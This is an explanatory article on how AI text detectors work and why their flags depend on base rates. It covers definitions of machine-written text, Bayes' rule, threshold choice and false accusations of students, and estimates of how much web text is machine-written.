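# AI text detectors, base rates and provenance when much online text is machine-written

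## What it means to say that a machine wrote a text

AI text detection means judging whether a piece of writing came from a person or from a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Universities use it on student essays, and publishers and employers use it on work they might print or pay for.

A detector is software that scores how closely a finished text resembles machine writing. It needs no secret key or record of where the text came from, so anyone can run one on any text. If the detector judges the text to be machine-written, the result is called a flag; otherwise it is called a clean result.

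Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, is older than language models. A stylometrist compares a text with writing known to be by a particular person or group. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) list the usual measures, including the frequency of function words such as "of" and "the", vocabulary richness and readability scores.

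A watermark is a statistical pattern that a language model's operator places in the model's word choices, and anyone who holds the secret key can test for it. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026), a paper on calibrating detectors, points out that the false-positive rate of this test follows from theory. The maker of an ordinary detector, by contrast, has to estimate the rate from a sample of human texts and hope that later texts are like the sample.

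A signed record travels with the text. The most important kind here is the Content Credential, a signed account of a file's origin and edits, called a manifest, that follows the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Schnell (2026) notes in *Who Wrote This?*, a paper on the mathematics of detection, that a valid signature does not show that the recorded history is true or complete.

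A detector's sensitivity is the share of machine-written texts that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags. The base rate, which does not depend on the detector, is the share of all texts in a given setting that are machine-written. Schnell imagines 10,000 essays with a base rate of 1%, so 100 are machine-written and 9,900 are human-written. A detector with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate, which most people would call very good, flags 95 of the machine-written essays and 495 of the human-written ones. Only 95 of the 590 flagged essays, or about 16%, are therefore machine-written.

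### What counts as AI-written

That count depends on every essay being clearly human-written or clearly machine-written, and a lot of writing is neither. About two-thirds of the writing tasks that people give ChatGPT involve editing, critiquing or translating text they supply, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*.

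Schnell describes several ways of working with a model and several possible meanings of "AI-generated". The following compares four of these ways of working against four of the meanings.

| How the writer worked | Do any machine words remain? | Are most words the machine's? | Was the first draft the machine's? | Did the plan or argument come from the machine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote a draft, had a model correct the grammar | A few | No | No | No |
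| Took an outline from a model, wrote every sentence | No | No | No | The plan did |
| Supplied the argument, got a machine draft, rebuilt every paragraph | Probably | Depends on the rebuilding | Yes | Not the argument |
| Developed the essay in a long exchange with a model | Probably | Depends | Depends | In part |

No row has the same answer in every column. Schnell's own paper is another example. GPT-5.6 Pro, an OpenAI model, proposed early structures and wrote parts of the early drafts, while Schnell chose the problem, corrected errors and rewrote most sections. The paper is at least partly AI-written by the first-draft rule, but probably not by the most-words rule.

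It helps to ask separately who supplied a text's content and who supplied its wording. *D2C-Routing* (2026), a paper on detecting texts of mixed origin, does this and gets four combinations, including human ideas in machine prose and machine ideas in human prose. *IdeaLens* (2026), a paper on detecting AI ideas, uses the same four. A single score for "AI-likeness" cannot show whether the content or the wording came from the machine.

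Even the wording of a text cannot always be divided into human and machine parts. Pangram, a company that sells a detector, contrasts two restaurant reviews. In one, a person writes the opening and ChatGPT adds more, so an observer could label each sentence by its author. In the other, a person writes a brief review and ChatGPT rephrases and expands all of it, so every sentence mixes the person's meaning with the model's words and there is no boundary between the two. Text like this, drafted by a person and revised by a model or the reverse, is AI-edited text.

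AI-edited text does not always fall between human and machine text. Shan and colleagues compared about 45,000 human-written and machine-generated documents with 273,420 edited ones. The generated documents had a more varied vocabulary than the human ones and a more even spread of words (higher "entropy"). Editing a human text also made its vocabulary slightly more varied, but it made the spread of words less even. A detector trained only on wholly generated text may therefore not work on edited text.

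### The rule behind an accuracy figure

Anyone who builds or tests a detector must first turn these histories into labels. Schnell formalizes this step. Let *Z* be the full history of how a document was produced, *X* the finished text, and *g* the rule that assigns the label *Y* = *g*(*Z*), which is either "human" or "AI". The detector receives only *X* and predicts *Y*. Its accuracy is how often its prediction matches *Y*, and this can be very high even when *g* has little to do with what the user wants to know.

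An experiment by Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, shows how much the rule matters. They distinguished seven definitions of AI-generated text. They then had 99 people write in an editor that logged edits, prompts and model responses, and kept 362 of the resulting texts. Because the logs showed how each sentence was produced, they could label the same sentences under different rules. One rule counted a sentence as AI if at least half of it came from a model. A more lenient rule counted such a sentence only if the writer had asked for more than language polishing.

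The team scored detectors by F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct. When they switched to the lenient rule, keeping the same sentences and software, the commercial detector GPTZero fell from 0.87 and Pangram from 0.85, both to about 0.25. GPTZero's false-positive rate rose from 18% to 54% and Pangram's from 34% to 60%. F1 fell partly because fewer sentences count as AI under the lenient rule. The test is also harsh, because the detectors had no access to the prompts. But many universities permit polishing, and a teacher marking an essay usually can't see the prompts either.

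Research datasets involve similar, unstated choices. Dycke and colleagues found that in two widely used collections of AI-polished text, every document is labeled "AI", including some in which none of the model's words remain.

Commercial rules also differ, most visibly on grammar tools. Turnitin, whose detector many universities use, defines a false positive as fully human-written text identified as AI. It reports that in most cases its detector did not flag ordinary corrections by Grammarly, a writing assistant, but says that text from Grammarly's generative features will probably be flagged. The University of Notre Dame's *Policy Update* (2024) is stricter. It treats Grammarly's suggestions as AI-generated text and warns that even a few of them can produce a 100% flag, which it says is "not a false positive". Under a rule that permits such tools, the same flag would be an error.

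Pangram (2025) tried to make the division between human and machine text less sharp by using four labels: fully human-written, lightly AI-assisted, moderately AI-assisted and fully AI-generated. Light assistance covers grammar fixes and translation, while moderate assistance covers added detail, changes of tone and restructuring. Max Spero, the company's chief executive, concedes that drawing the line between categories is "more of an art than a science". At launch, only subscribers had the two middle labels by default. Free users saw lightly assisted text labelled as human and moderately assisted text labelled as AI-generated, so two teachers checking the same essay could reach different conclusions about who wrote it. The error rate also depends on which labels count as errors. Pangram reported that its software labelled about 1 in 15,000 human essays "fully AI-generated", but gave about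 1 in 625 some label other than "fully human-written".

### From resemblance to a broken rule

A teacher who reports a student after a detector flags their work has made several inferences, usually without noticing. Schnell separates them into four claims: the text resembles machine writing, a machine produced it, this person used a machine in a particular way, and this person broke a rule. Each claim is stronger than the one before and needs further support.

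To conclude that a machine wrote a text because it resembles machine writing, the teacher needs to know that the detector works on this kind of writing, that its makers' definition of "AI" fits the case, and roughly what the base rate of machine-written texts is. People also write predictable prose. *Human-Written Content Flagged as AI*, a help page from the detection company Originality.ai, lists recipes, legal language, scientific writing and five-paragraph essays among the human texts that can score high.

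Even if a model produced some of the sentences, the text does not show whether the student pasted them from ChatGPT, accepted suggestions from an editing tool, put their own draft through translation software, or handed in someone else's work. Turnitin sells a separate product for the last case. It uses file metadata and language analysis to assess whether someone other than the student wrote an assignment, but it cannot show whether the writer was a machine.

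Establishing what a person did requires evidence of how the text was produced, such as drafts, version histories, notes, supervised writing or oral questioning. In its *Casework note* on AI, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which reviews student complaints in England and Wales, expects the university to prove the conduct, without requiring the student to disprove it. According to the note, it can help to ask for notes and drafts, explain what any metadata seems to show, and compare the work openly with the student's earlier assignments.

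People can know how a text was produced and still misdescribe it. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) recounts the case of a student who told a misconduct panel that, as a non-native speaker of English, they had looked up synonyms on Google. The panel recorded this as a confession to paraphrasing with AI. The OIA partly upheld the student's complaint.

The last inference, from conduct to breach, depends on what the rules allowed. Two cases in the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) illustrate this. In the first, Turnitin had flagged an international student's coursework, and the student said that they had used Grammarly and believed this was permitted. The oral examination tested their knowledge of the subject but gave them no chance to explain how they had worked, and the university never seriously considered the point about Grammarly. The OIA upheld the complaint. In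 the second, a student told examiners that they had used AI to help write a dissertation, but had not declared it on the form the university required. The OIA rejected that complaint. The student's own account and the blank declaration were enough to establish the breach without a detector score.

### What a percentage means

Schnell's paper opens with an instructor who pastes an essay into a detector and reads "98% AI-generated". What this figure means depends on the product, but most people take it to mean a 98% chance that a machine wrote the essay.

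Turnitin's software gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1, labels the sentences above a threshold as AI, and reports their share of all the sentences it evaluated. It leaves out lists, headings and references, and it shows no figure for results between 1% and 19%, where false positives are more common. If 49 of 50 evaluated sentences pass the threshold, the screen shows 98%, no matter how far above the threshold they score.

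GPTZero's percentages show the model's confidence that a whole document belongs to a class (AI, mixed or human), and GPTZero warns that "100% AI" does not mean that a machine wrote every sentence. In an example from GPTZero's *How to Understand Your AI Scan Results*, a human article polished by ChatGPT scores 4% AI, 57% mixed and 39% human. A reader who took the 4% for the machine's share of the text would think that ChatGPT had barely changed the article.

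Originality.ai has described its score in two different ways. Its help page, updated in July 2026, describes the score as a confidence signal, not the percentage of words written by AI. *Is That Text AI or Not*, the company's guide to version 5.0 of its detector, describes the score as the percentage of AI involvement in the text, and later on the same page as an indication of confidence.

Pangram instead trained version 3.0 of its model to estimate how far AI editing had moved a text from its human original. When ChatGPT cleaned up one human paragraph, the result scored 0.52 and Pangram labelled it lightly edited. When ChatGPT was asked for more vibrant language, the score was 0.79, or moderately edited. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company rescaled the output in May 2026 so that "moderately AI-assisted" began at 0.5. Applying the new cut-offs to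 the old score of 0.52 would therefore give the wrong label. According to eesel AI's *Pangram 4*, the score in version 4 is the probability that the text is AI-generated plus half the probability that it is AI-assisted. A score of 0.62 could therefore come from a 62% chance of generation and no chance of assistance, or from a 24% chance of generation and a 76% chance of assistance.

GPTZero's *How do I use and interpret the results from your API?*, a page for software developers, comes closest to the instructor's interpretation. There, 90% means that the detector's classification is correct 90% of the time "on similar documents". Those documents must also have a similar mix of human and machine work, because a detector calibrated on equal numbers of each will not give correct probabilities in a class where, say, one essay in fifty comes from a machine. An instructor who knew that the class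 had the same mix as the company's reference documents could take the figure more or less at face value, but few instructors can know that.

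## How the share of machine text changes what a result proves

OpenAI released a free detector on January 31, 2023, and withdrew it on July 20 because of its "low rate of accuracy". According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), the detector flagged 26% of the machine-written texts and 9% of the human-written texts in a "challenge set" of English writing. OpenAI had adjusted the threshold to keep false positives low, and it warned users not to base decisions mainly on the tool.

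A teacher looking at a flagged essay needs to know the chance that a machine wrote it. Tarran (2023), in *OpenAI’s text classifier won’t calm fears about AI-written homework*, worked this out for 1,000 pieces of homework. If 5% of them are machine-written, the classifier flags 13 of the 50 machine-written pieces and 86 of the 950 human-written ones, so only about 13% of its flags are right. Tarran took the 5% from a poll at Stanford University, where about that share of respondents reported handing in text from ChatGPT with little or no editing. In the same poll, 17% had used ChatGPT for final assignments or exams, and at that base rate 37% of flags are right. Another survey found that 30% of college students had used ChatGPT for homework, which would make slightly more than half of the flags right. These polls counted students, and a student who used ChatGPT once did not necessarily use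 it for everything, so the true share of machine-written homework was probably lower.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule links the detector's error rates to the number the teacher wants. Write *M* for "a machine wrote the text", *H* for "a person wrote it" and *R* for the detector's result, and read the vertical bar as "given". Then

P(*M* | *R*) = P(*R* | *M*) × P(*M*) / P(*R*)

P(*H* | *R*) = P(*R* | *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*R*)

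Dividing the upper line by the lower one removes P(*R*), the overall frequency of the result:

P(*M* | *R*) / P(*H* | *R*) = (P(*M*) / P(*H*)) × (P(*R* | *M*) / P(*R* | *H*))

The fraction P(*M*) / P(*H*) is the odds that a machine wrote the text before anyone runs the detector. A base rate of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The last factor is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the result is if the text is machine-written than if it is human-written. In words,

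odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio.

For a flag, the likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. For a clean result, it is the share of machine texts the detector misses divided by the share of human texts it correctly passes, or (1 − sensitivity) / (1 − false-positive rate). OpenAI's classifier had a ratio of 0.26 / 0.09, about 2.9, for a flag and 0.74 / 0.91, about 0.81, for a clean result. If the probability that a text is machine-written starts at 5%, the odds are 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 2.9 gives 0.15, which is a probability of 0.15 / 1.15, or 13%, as Tarran also found by counting. A clean result was nearly worthless because it lowered the probability only from 5% to about 4%.

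*Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on how generative AI produces false positives in science, notes that the statistician I. J. Good called the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the "weight of evidence". A result that is equally common among human and machine texts has a likelihood ratio of 1 and therefore zero weight, so collecting more such results doesn't help show whether a text is machine-written.

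How strongly a flag indicates machine text depends mostly on the false-positive rate. A detector with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate is 90 times as likely to flag a machine text as a human one. Perfect sensitivity would raise this ratio only to 100, while cutting false positives to 0.1% would raise it to 900. The same cut would add almost nothing to the evidence from a clean result, which depends mainly on how many machine texts the detector misses. A company that lowers its false-positive rate therefore makes its flags stronger evidence but leaves its clean results about as informative as before, or less informative if it lowers the rate by raising the threshold.

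The odds form can also correct a percentage for a new setting. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) uses it this way for medical classifiers. Suppose a detector's "98% AI" is a true probability in a collection where half the texts are machine-written. The starting odds there are even and the final odds are 98 to 2, so the detector's result must multiply the odds by 49. In a class where one essay in fifty is machine-written, the starting odds are 1 to 49. Multiplying them by 49 gives even odds, so an essay marked "98% AI" in that class has a 50% probability of being machine-written.

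### One detector at five base rates

The next table shows what happens when the detector with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate checks 10,000 texts.

| Base rate | Machine texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Flags that are right | Human texts with a clean result | Machine texts with a clean result | Clean results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% | 9,801 | 10 | 99.9% |
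| 10% | 900 | 90 | 91% | 8,910 | 100 | 99% |
| 25% | 2,250 | 75 | 97% | 7,425 | 250 | 97% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 50 | 99% | 4,950 | 500 | 91% |
| 90% | 8,100 | 10 | 99.9% | 990 | 900 | 52% |

The likelihood ratios are the same in every row, 90 for a flag and about one tenth for a clean result, and only the starting odds differ. At a base rate of 1%, wrong flags outnumber right ones, as in Schnell's example. At 90%, the detector clears 990 human texts and misses 900 machine ones, so a text with a clean result is only slightly more likely to be human than machine-written.

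A flag can become more reliable while adding less to what the reader already knew. At a base rate of 10%, a flag raises the probability of machine authorship to 91%, the largest increase in the table. At a base rate of 90%, it raises the probability to 99.9%, but someone who called every text machine-written without a detector would already be right nine times in ten. Clean results show the opposite pattern. They are almost always right when machine text is rare, but so is the guess that every text is human-written. At a base rate of 90%, a clean result should change the reader's estimate considerably, since it raises the probability of human authorship from 10% to 52%, but that is still far from proof.

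Doctors face the same reversal. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* (Habibzadeh, 2025) considers a blood test for prostate cancer with 72% sensitivity and a 7% false-positive rate. For an 80-year-old man whose chance of cancer is already about 80%, a positive result raises that chance to 98%. A negative result lowers it only to 55%, so he is still more likely than not to have cancer.

The predictive summary index combines the two kinds of result in one number. It is the share of flags that are right plus the share of clean results that are right, minus 1. *Utility of the Predictive Summary Index for Comparison of Diagnostic Protocols*, a paper on tests for the muscle disease myasthenia gravis, shows that the index rises and then falls as a condition becomes more common. If a test has a lower error rate on healthy people than on sick ones, the peak lies below 50%. For the detector in the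 table, the peak is almost exactly at 25%, where the index is 0.94, compared with about 0.5 at base rates of 1% and 90%.

That is close to the current share of public web pages that are machine-written or machine-edited, which *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) put at about 24% in August 2026. A detector this good would therefore be about as useful on web pages now as it will ever be. If the share keeps rising, clean results will become less reliable, and at a base rate of 50%, one in eleven would be wrong.

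### What it takes to certify a text as human

Some people, such as a publisher that wants to print only human writing, care more about clean results than about flags. Suppose that 90% of the texts the publisher receives are machine-written and that it wants to be 95% sure each text it accepts is human-written.

Before the test, the odds that a person wrote a given text are 1 to 9. To be 95% sure, the publisher needs odds of 19 to 1. A clean result must therefore be 19 × 9 = 171 times as probable for a human text as for a machine text. If the detector passes 99% of human texts, it can miss at most 0.99 / 171, or about 0.58%, of machine texts, so its sensitivity must be above 99.4%.

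Fewer false positives would barely help. When 90% of texts are machine-written, even a detector that never flagged a human text could miss at most 0.585% of machine texts if 95% of the texts it passes must be human-written. A lower base rate helps much more. The largest acceptable miss rate is about 5% when half of the texts are machine-written and about 16% when a quarter are. Below a base rate of 5%, the publisher could meet the 95% target without a detector.

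To show with 95% confidence that a detector's miss rate is below 0.58%, a tester would need more than 500 machine-written texts, even if the detector caught every one. Those texts would also have to resemble the ones the publisher receives. Visokay and colleagues tested an openly released Pangram model on several collections not used in its training, and its sensitivity to English text with any AI involvement ranged from 66% to 100%. A publisher might be able to certify submissions that resembled the easiest collection, but not ones that resembled the hardest.

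False-positive rates are much easier to measure than miss rates, because there is plenty of writing from before ChatGPT. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) used applicants' essays from before ChatGPT's release to check how often GPTZero and Pangram flagged human work. The researchers did not know which later applicants had used AI, so they could not estimate the miss rate in the same way. They relied instead on earlier studies, which had found few misses on text written entirely by AI. An institution therefore can't readily measure the miss rate on its own texts, even though that error rate matters most for certification.

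The miss rate also depends on how the tester scores "mixed" verdicts. In its tests of three detectors, the research group Epoch AI counts a "mixed" verdict on a wholly machine-written passage as a miss. An institution could count it as a flag instead, and would then miss fewer machine-written texts but wrongly flag more human-written ones. In the admissions study, counting GPTZero's "mixed" labels as AI and accepting lower-confidence results raised the false-positive rate about tenfold.

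### The honest writer's risk

A person who writes every word of an essay still has some chance of being flagged. This chance, P(flag | *H*), is the false-positive rate, and it does not depend on the base rate, the share of essays written by machine.

Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, imagine an academic conference that receives 20,000 submissions and runs a detector with 80% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate. If 5% of the authors broke the rules on AI, the detector flags 800 of the 1,000 violators and 190 of the 19,000 others. If 1% broke the rules, it flags 160 of the 200 violators and 198 of the 19,800 others. The innocent share of the flagged authors rises from about one in five to more than half, but an author who followed the rules has a 1% risk in both cases. What does change this risk is the threshold. If the conference relaxes it until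 the false-positive rate is 5%, the detector flags 990 compliant authors instead of 198. (The example generously assumes that it catches no more violators.)

The number of wrongly flagged people can fall while each human writer's risk stays the same. In the earlier table, the number drops from 99 to 10 as the base rate rises from 1% to 90%, but only because the number of human writers drops from 9,900 to 1,000. Each of them still has a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged on a single text, and someone who submits many texts faces that risk each time.

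The base rate affects what happens after a text is flagged. When 1% of texts are machine-written, about half of the flagged writers are innocent, so a panel that hears a denial has good reason to take it seriously. At 90%, only about one in 811 flagged writers is innocent. An honest writer who denies using AI then faces the same evidence but is much less likely to be believed.

### Where to set the threshold

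Someone has to decide how high a detector's score must be before it counts against the writer. One common answer is to minimize the total cost of errors. Let *F* be the harm done by a false accusation and *L* the harm done by letting a machine text pass. Given some evidence *x*, accusing the writer has an expected cost of *F* × P(*H* | *x*), and doing nothing has an expected cost of *L* × P(*M* | *x*). *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020), which credits the rule to the computer scientist Charles Elkan, gives the condition under which the accusation is cheaper:

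P(*M* | *x*) > *F* / (*F* + *L*)

If a false accusation is 20 times as harmful as a miss, the institution should accuse when the probability of machine authorship is above 20/21, or about 95%. This sounds suitably cautious, and the 95% applies at every base rate. However, the strength of the evidence needed to reach 95% does not stay the same. Putting the odds form of Bayes' rule into the condition gives

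likelihood ratio of *x* > (*F* / *L*) × (P(*H*) / P(*M*))

As the base rate rises, P(*H*) / P(*M*) falls, and weaker evidence is enough.

To see how this affects honest writers, suppose that the scores of human and machine texts follow two bell curves of equal width, just far enough apart that one threshold gives the familiar 90% sensitivity and 1% false-positive rate. In the next table, the cost rule sets the threshold.

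| Base rate | Likelihood ratio required | False-positive rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,980 | 0.005% | 38% |
| 10% | 180 | 0.06% | 64% |
| 25% | 60 | 0.16% | 75% |
| 50% | 20 | 0.42% | 83% |
| 90% | 2.2 | 2.1% | 94% |

An honest writer's risk of being falsely accused is more than 400 times as high in the bottom row as in the top row, though the writer has done nothing differently. Total false accusations also rise, from fewer than one per 10,000 texts to about 21, even though there are far fewer honest writers.

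At a base rate of 90%, even flags from OpenAI's withdrawn classifier meet the rule, because their likelihood ratio was 2.9 and the required minimum is 2.2. About 96% of those flags would be right, which satisfies the 95% standard, but 9% of honest writers would face an accusation.

The rule makes sense when only the total matters. *Bayesian Receiver Operating Characteristic Estimation of Multiple Tests*, a study of tuberculosis tests for cattle in Chad, includes a version of it as one way to choose a cut-off. This version weights missed infections by how common the disease is and how serious a miss is, and adds the false positives among healthy animals. A herd owner may well accept losing a few more healthy cows if most of the herd is infected, but it is harder to tell a student to accept a higher risk of a false accusation because their classmates cheat.

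Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, propose a different rule, a "policy cap". The institution first decides the highest rate of false accusations it will accept, then uses that rate to set the threshold, as Chicago Booth's *How Institutions Can Avoid Making False Claims of AI Use* explains. Jabarian and Imas's strict cap is 0.5%. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia also want the rate fixed in advance, arguing that an institution can choose it honestly only before seeing any cases.

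In the bell-curve example, a detector with false positives capped at 0.5% catches about 85% of machine texts at every base rate. An honest writer's risk of being wrongly flagged no longer grows as other people use more AI. However, at a base rate of 90%, the detector misses more machine texts than it would under the cost rule.

Even with a cap on false positives, a flag may be weak evidence. At a base rate of 1%, only 63% of the flags in this example would be right. Tarran compares such figures with legal standards of proof. Civil courts generally need to be more than 50% sure, while judges in surveys have put "beyond reasonable doubt" between 80% and 99%. A 63% probability would therefore meet the civil standard but not the criminal one. An institution needs both the cap and a minimum probability for acting on a flag. If a text meets the cap but not the minimum, Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia recommend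 that the procedure return "insufficient evidence", particularly for short texts with no record of how the author worked.

Even when a detector's average false-positive rate is capped, the rate for some people can be far higher. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) gives each student their own false-positive rate, since some people naturally write more like a language model than others. The detector's sensitivity can exceed a student's false-positive rate by no more than the "total variation distance" between that student's writing and machine output, which is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that the student's text falls in the set and the probability that the machine's does. If the student whose writing is closest to machine output is at a distance of 0.05, and the university insists on a false-positive rate of at most 1%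 for every student, the detector can catch at most 6% of machine essays. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real distances. The limit holds for any detector that sees only one finished text, whatever the base rate.

### When the error rates move with the base rate

All these calculations assume that sensitivity and the false-positive rate stay fixed while the base rate changes. Statisticians call this "label shift", meaning that the proportions of human and machine texts change but the kind of text within each group stays the same. There are several reasons to doubt this assumption.

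Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) points out that many diseases lie on a continuum, as diabetes does with blood sugar, and that tests make most of their mistakes on people near the dividing line. If the whole population shifts toward the disease, more healthy people end up just short of the line and the test wrongly flags more of them. In one of the paper's simulations, such a shift changed sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy people whom the test correctly clears) by up to 30 percentage points and the likelihood ratios about tenfold.

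Whether the same is true of writing depends on why the base rate rises. If everyone leans a little more on language models, more texts will count as machine-written, but more will also only just count as human, such as essays with a few phrases from a grammar tool, so the false-positive rate will probably rise. If instead some students switch from writing everything themselves to pasting everything from ChatGPT, and the rest carry on as before, fixed error rates are a reasonable approximation.

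Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses of medical tests, in which specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each one-point rise in the disease's prevalence. There is no reason to expect the same numbers for detectors, but they can illustrate how much such a shift could matter. Suppose the base rate rises from 10% to 50% and the false-positive rate rises by 0.1 points for each of those 40 points, from 1% to 5%. About 95% of flags would then be right, compared with 99% if the false-positive rate had stayed at 1%. That is a small loss for the accuser, but an honest writer would be five times as likely to be flagged.

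Choosing which texts to test also changes what a flag proves. A teacher who runs only suspicious essays through a detector raises the base rate among the tested essays, but probably raises the false positive rate too, because the detector is likely to flag many of the human essays that sounded machine-written to the teacher. Each flag is therefore less trustworthy than the higher base rate alone would suggest.

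The way a detector is evaluated can also make it look better than it is. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a test for bacterial infection that has 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity when researchers compare hospital patients who have an infection with patients from an orthopedic clinic. In the general population, its sensitivity is 72% and its specificity is 92%. If 10% of patients have an infection, a positive result is right 78% of the time using the hospital figures, but 50% of the time using the general-population figures. A company that tests its detector only on polished human articles and raw chatbot output is doing much the same as the hospital study, because it leaves out the hard cases in between.

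Error rates also vary with the kind of writing. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) concludes that no existing detector performs consistently well across all types of writing task. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) examined 642 published abstracts and found that long words and academic vocabulary went with higher AI scores outside the sciences. Science and engineering abstracts full of symbols got lower scores, even after an AI had rewritten them. A history department and a physics department with the same base rate should therefore interpret the same flag differently.

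Visokay and colleagues set their open Pangram model to give 1% false positives on a standard collection of human English text. They then ran it on web pages from 2019 to 2021, when almost nothing online was machine-written, and it flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. The errors clustered on particular websites, which suggests that the model was reacting to page templates.

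These differences affect how much a flag proves about an individual page. Suppose that a quarter of pages are machine-written and the model catches 73% of them, roughly its sensitivity on unfamiliar collections of English text. With a 1% false positive rate, 96% of its flags would be right. At the false positive rates the team measured, 84% would be right on English-only pages and 46% on bilingual ones. Pangram's commercial version 4 is less prone to false positives, having flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from the same years.

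Old pages cannot show how often a detector flags what people write today, because human writing may have changed since then. Visokay and colleagues therefore let both error rates in their statistical model shift once after 2021, within a limit they set in advance. They need the limit because flags alone cannot show whether a rise after 2021 came from more machine text or from a detector that had become better at catching it.

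## How much online text is machine-written

In August 2026, about a quarter of public web pages contained text that a language model had written or edited, according to the largest study so far. Most online text is therefore not yet machine-written. But new articles are split nearly evenly between human and machine writing, and in a few narrow categories, such as one newspaper chain's weather reports, a large majority of the text is already machine-written. The Axios article *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* attributes to Europol, the European police agency, a 2022 forecast that 90% of online content would be AI-generated by 2026.

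### Pages already on the web

The estimate of a quarter comes from Visokay and colleagues, who sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 scans made between January 2019 and August 2026 by Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that scans the public web roughly once a month. They counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text (about 80 English words), which made up 58% of the archive. After correcting for detector errors, they estimated that 23.6% of these pages in the August 2026 scan contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, though the share varied a lot by kind of page.

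| Kind of page | Share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .net | 20.4% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| 300 words or more | 30.2% |
| Under 150 words | 15.2% |
| Least-linked sites | 27.5% |
| Most-linked sites | 11.6% |

These groups overlap, so some of the differences could come from the mix of pages in each. But giving .com and .gov the same mix of languages, lengths and link positions shrank the gap between them only from 24 percentage points to 19.

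The last two rows use PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the sites linking to a site. The top group is a few hundred domains such as WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union. Small businesses, local clubs and personal sites are at the other end. The two lowest-scoring of the six groups hold 71% of the pages and account for 79% of the growth since December 2021. Someone who mostly reads large, well-known sites probably sees less machine text than the overall figure suggests. Search engines may also reduce how much of it people see. Axios reports a study by the marketing agency Graphite in which 86% of the articles ranking in Google Search were human-written.

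Common Crawl can't reach pages behind logins or inside apps, and some paywalled sites block it. The 500-character minimum also removes most individual posts, comments and reviews. The estimate therefore covers long-form web text and gives no base rate for social media.

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center essay, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used the same archive and got a much lower number. They sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 scans between January 2021 and July 2026, and their detector flagged 10% of the pages in the last scan. The domains ranked in the same order as in the table. In the first half of 2026, the detector flagged about 9% of .com pages, 5% of .org pages, and around 1% of .edu and .gov pages. The .gov figure is very weak evidence because it rests on five flagged pages out of 669, and the same detector flagged 0.2%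 to 0.4% of .gov pages before ChatGPT existed.

### New pages and articles

Web archives contain many pages written before chatbots could have produced them. Bestvater and colleagues found that 10% of pages in July 2026 were flagged, but the share was 35% when they looked only at pages dated after ChatGPT's release. According to Pew Research Center's methodology, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and these are not a random selection. If dated pages were typical, the figures would imply that only about a quarter of the English pages in the scan were newer than ChatGPT. More likely, dated pages include many blogs and articles, which people write with AI more often than other pages.

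For *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled pages by the month in which the Internet Archive first saved them, from August 2022 to May 2025, and ran the longest paragraph of each English page through version 3 of Pangram's detector. By mid-2025 it classified roughly 35% of new pages as AI-generated or AI-assisted, which matches Pew's figure. The match is weaker evidence of agreement than Pew takes it to be, because Dolezal and colleagues measured the pages appearing in a given month, while Pew's 35% covers pages accumulated over more than three and a half years, including many from early 2023, when few people were publishing machine text.

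Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026) gives the highest of the main estimates. The agency ran three commercial detectors on each of 55,400 dated English articles from Common Crawl and averaged the results. It counted an article as AI if the detectors attributed most of its text to AI (for GPTZero, which doesn't report proportions, a "mixed" verdict was enough). The AI share reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two. It then levelled off, at 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026. Graphite guesses that publishers lost interest because AI articles do badly in search results.

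This plateau seems to conflict with Visokay and colleagues' finding that the machine-written share of all pages rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and has risen by 8.1 points a year since. If the machine-written share of new pages is constant, the share of all pages should still rise as new pages dilute the old human ones, but the rise should slow down. Suppose a fifth of the archive is new each year and half of the new pages are machine-written. An archive that starts at 16% goes to 22.8% after one year and 28.2% after two, so the yearly gain falls from 6.8 points to 5.4. For the gain to grow, either the web must be replacing its pages faster, or machine text must be spreading in pages that Graphite did not count, such as product pages and business sites. The second seems more likely, since Graphite counted only articles and listicles.

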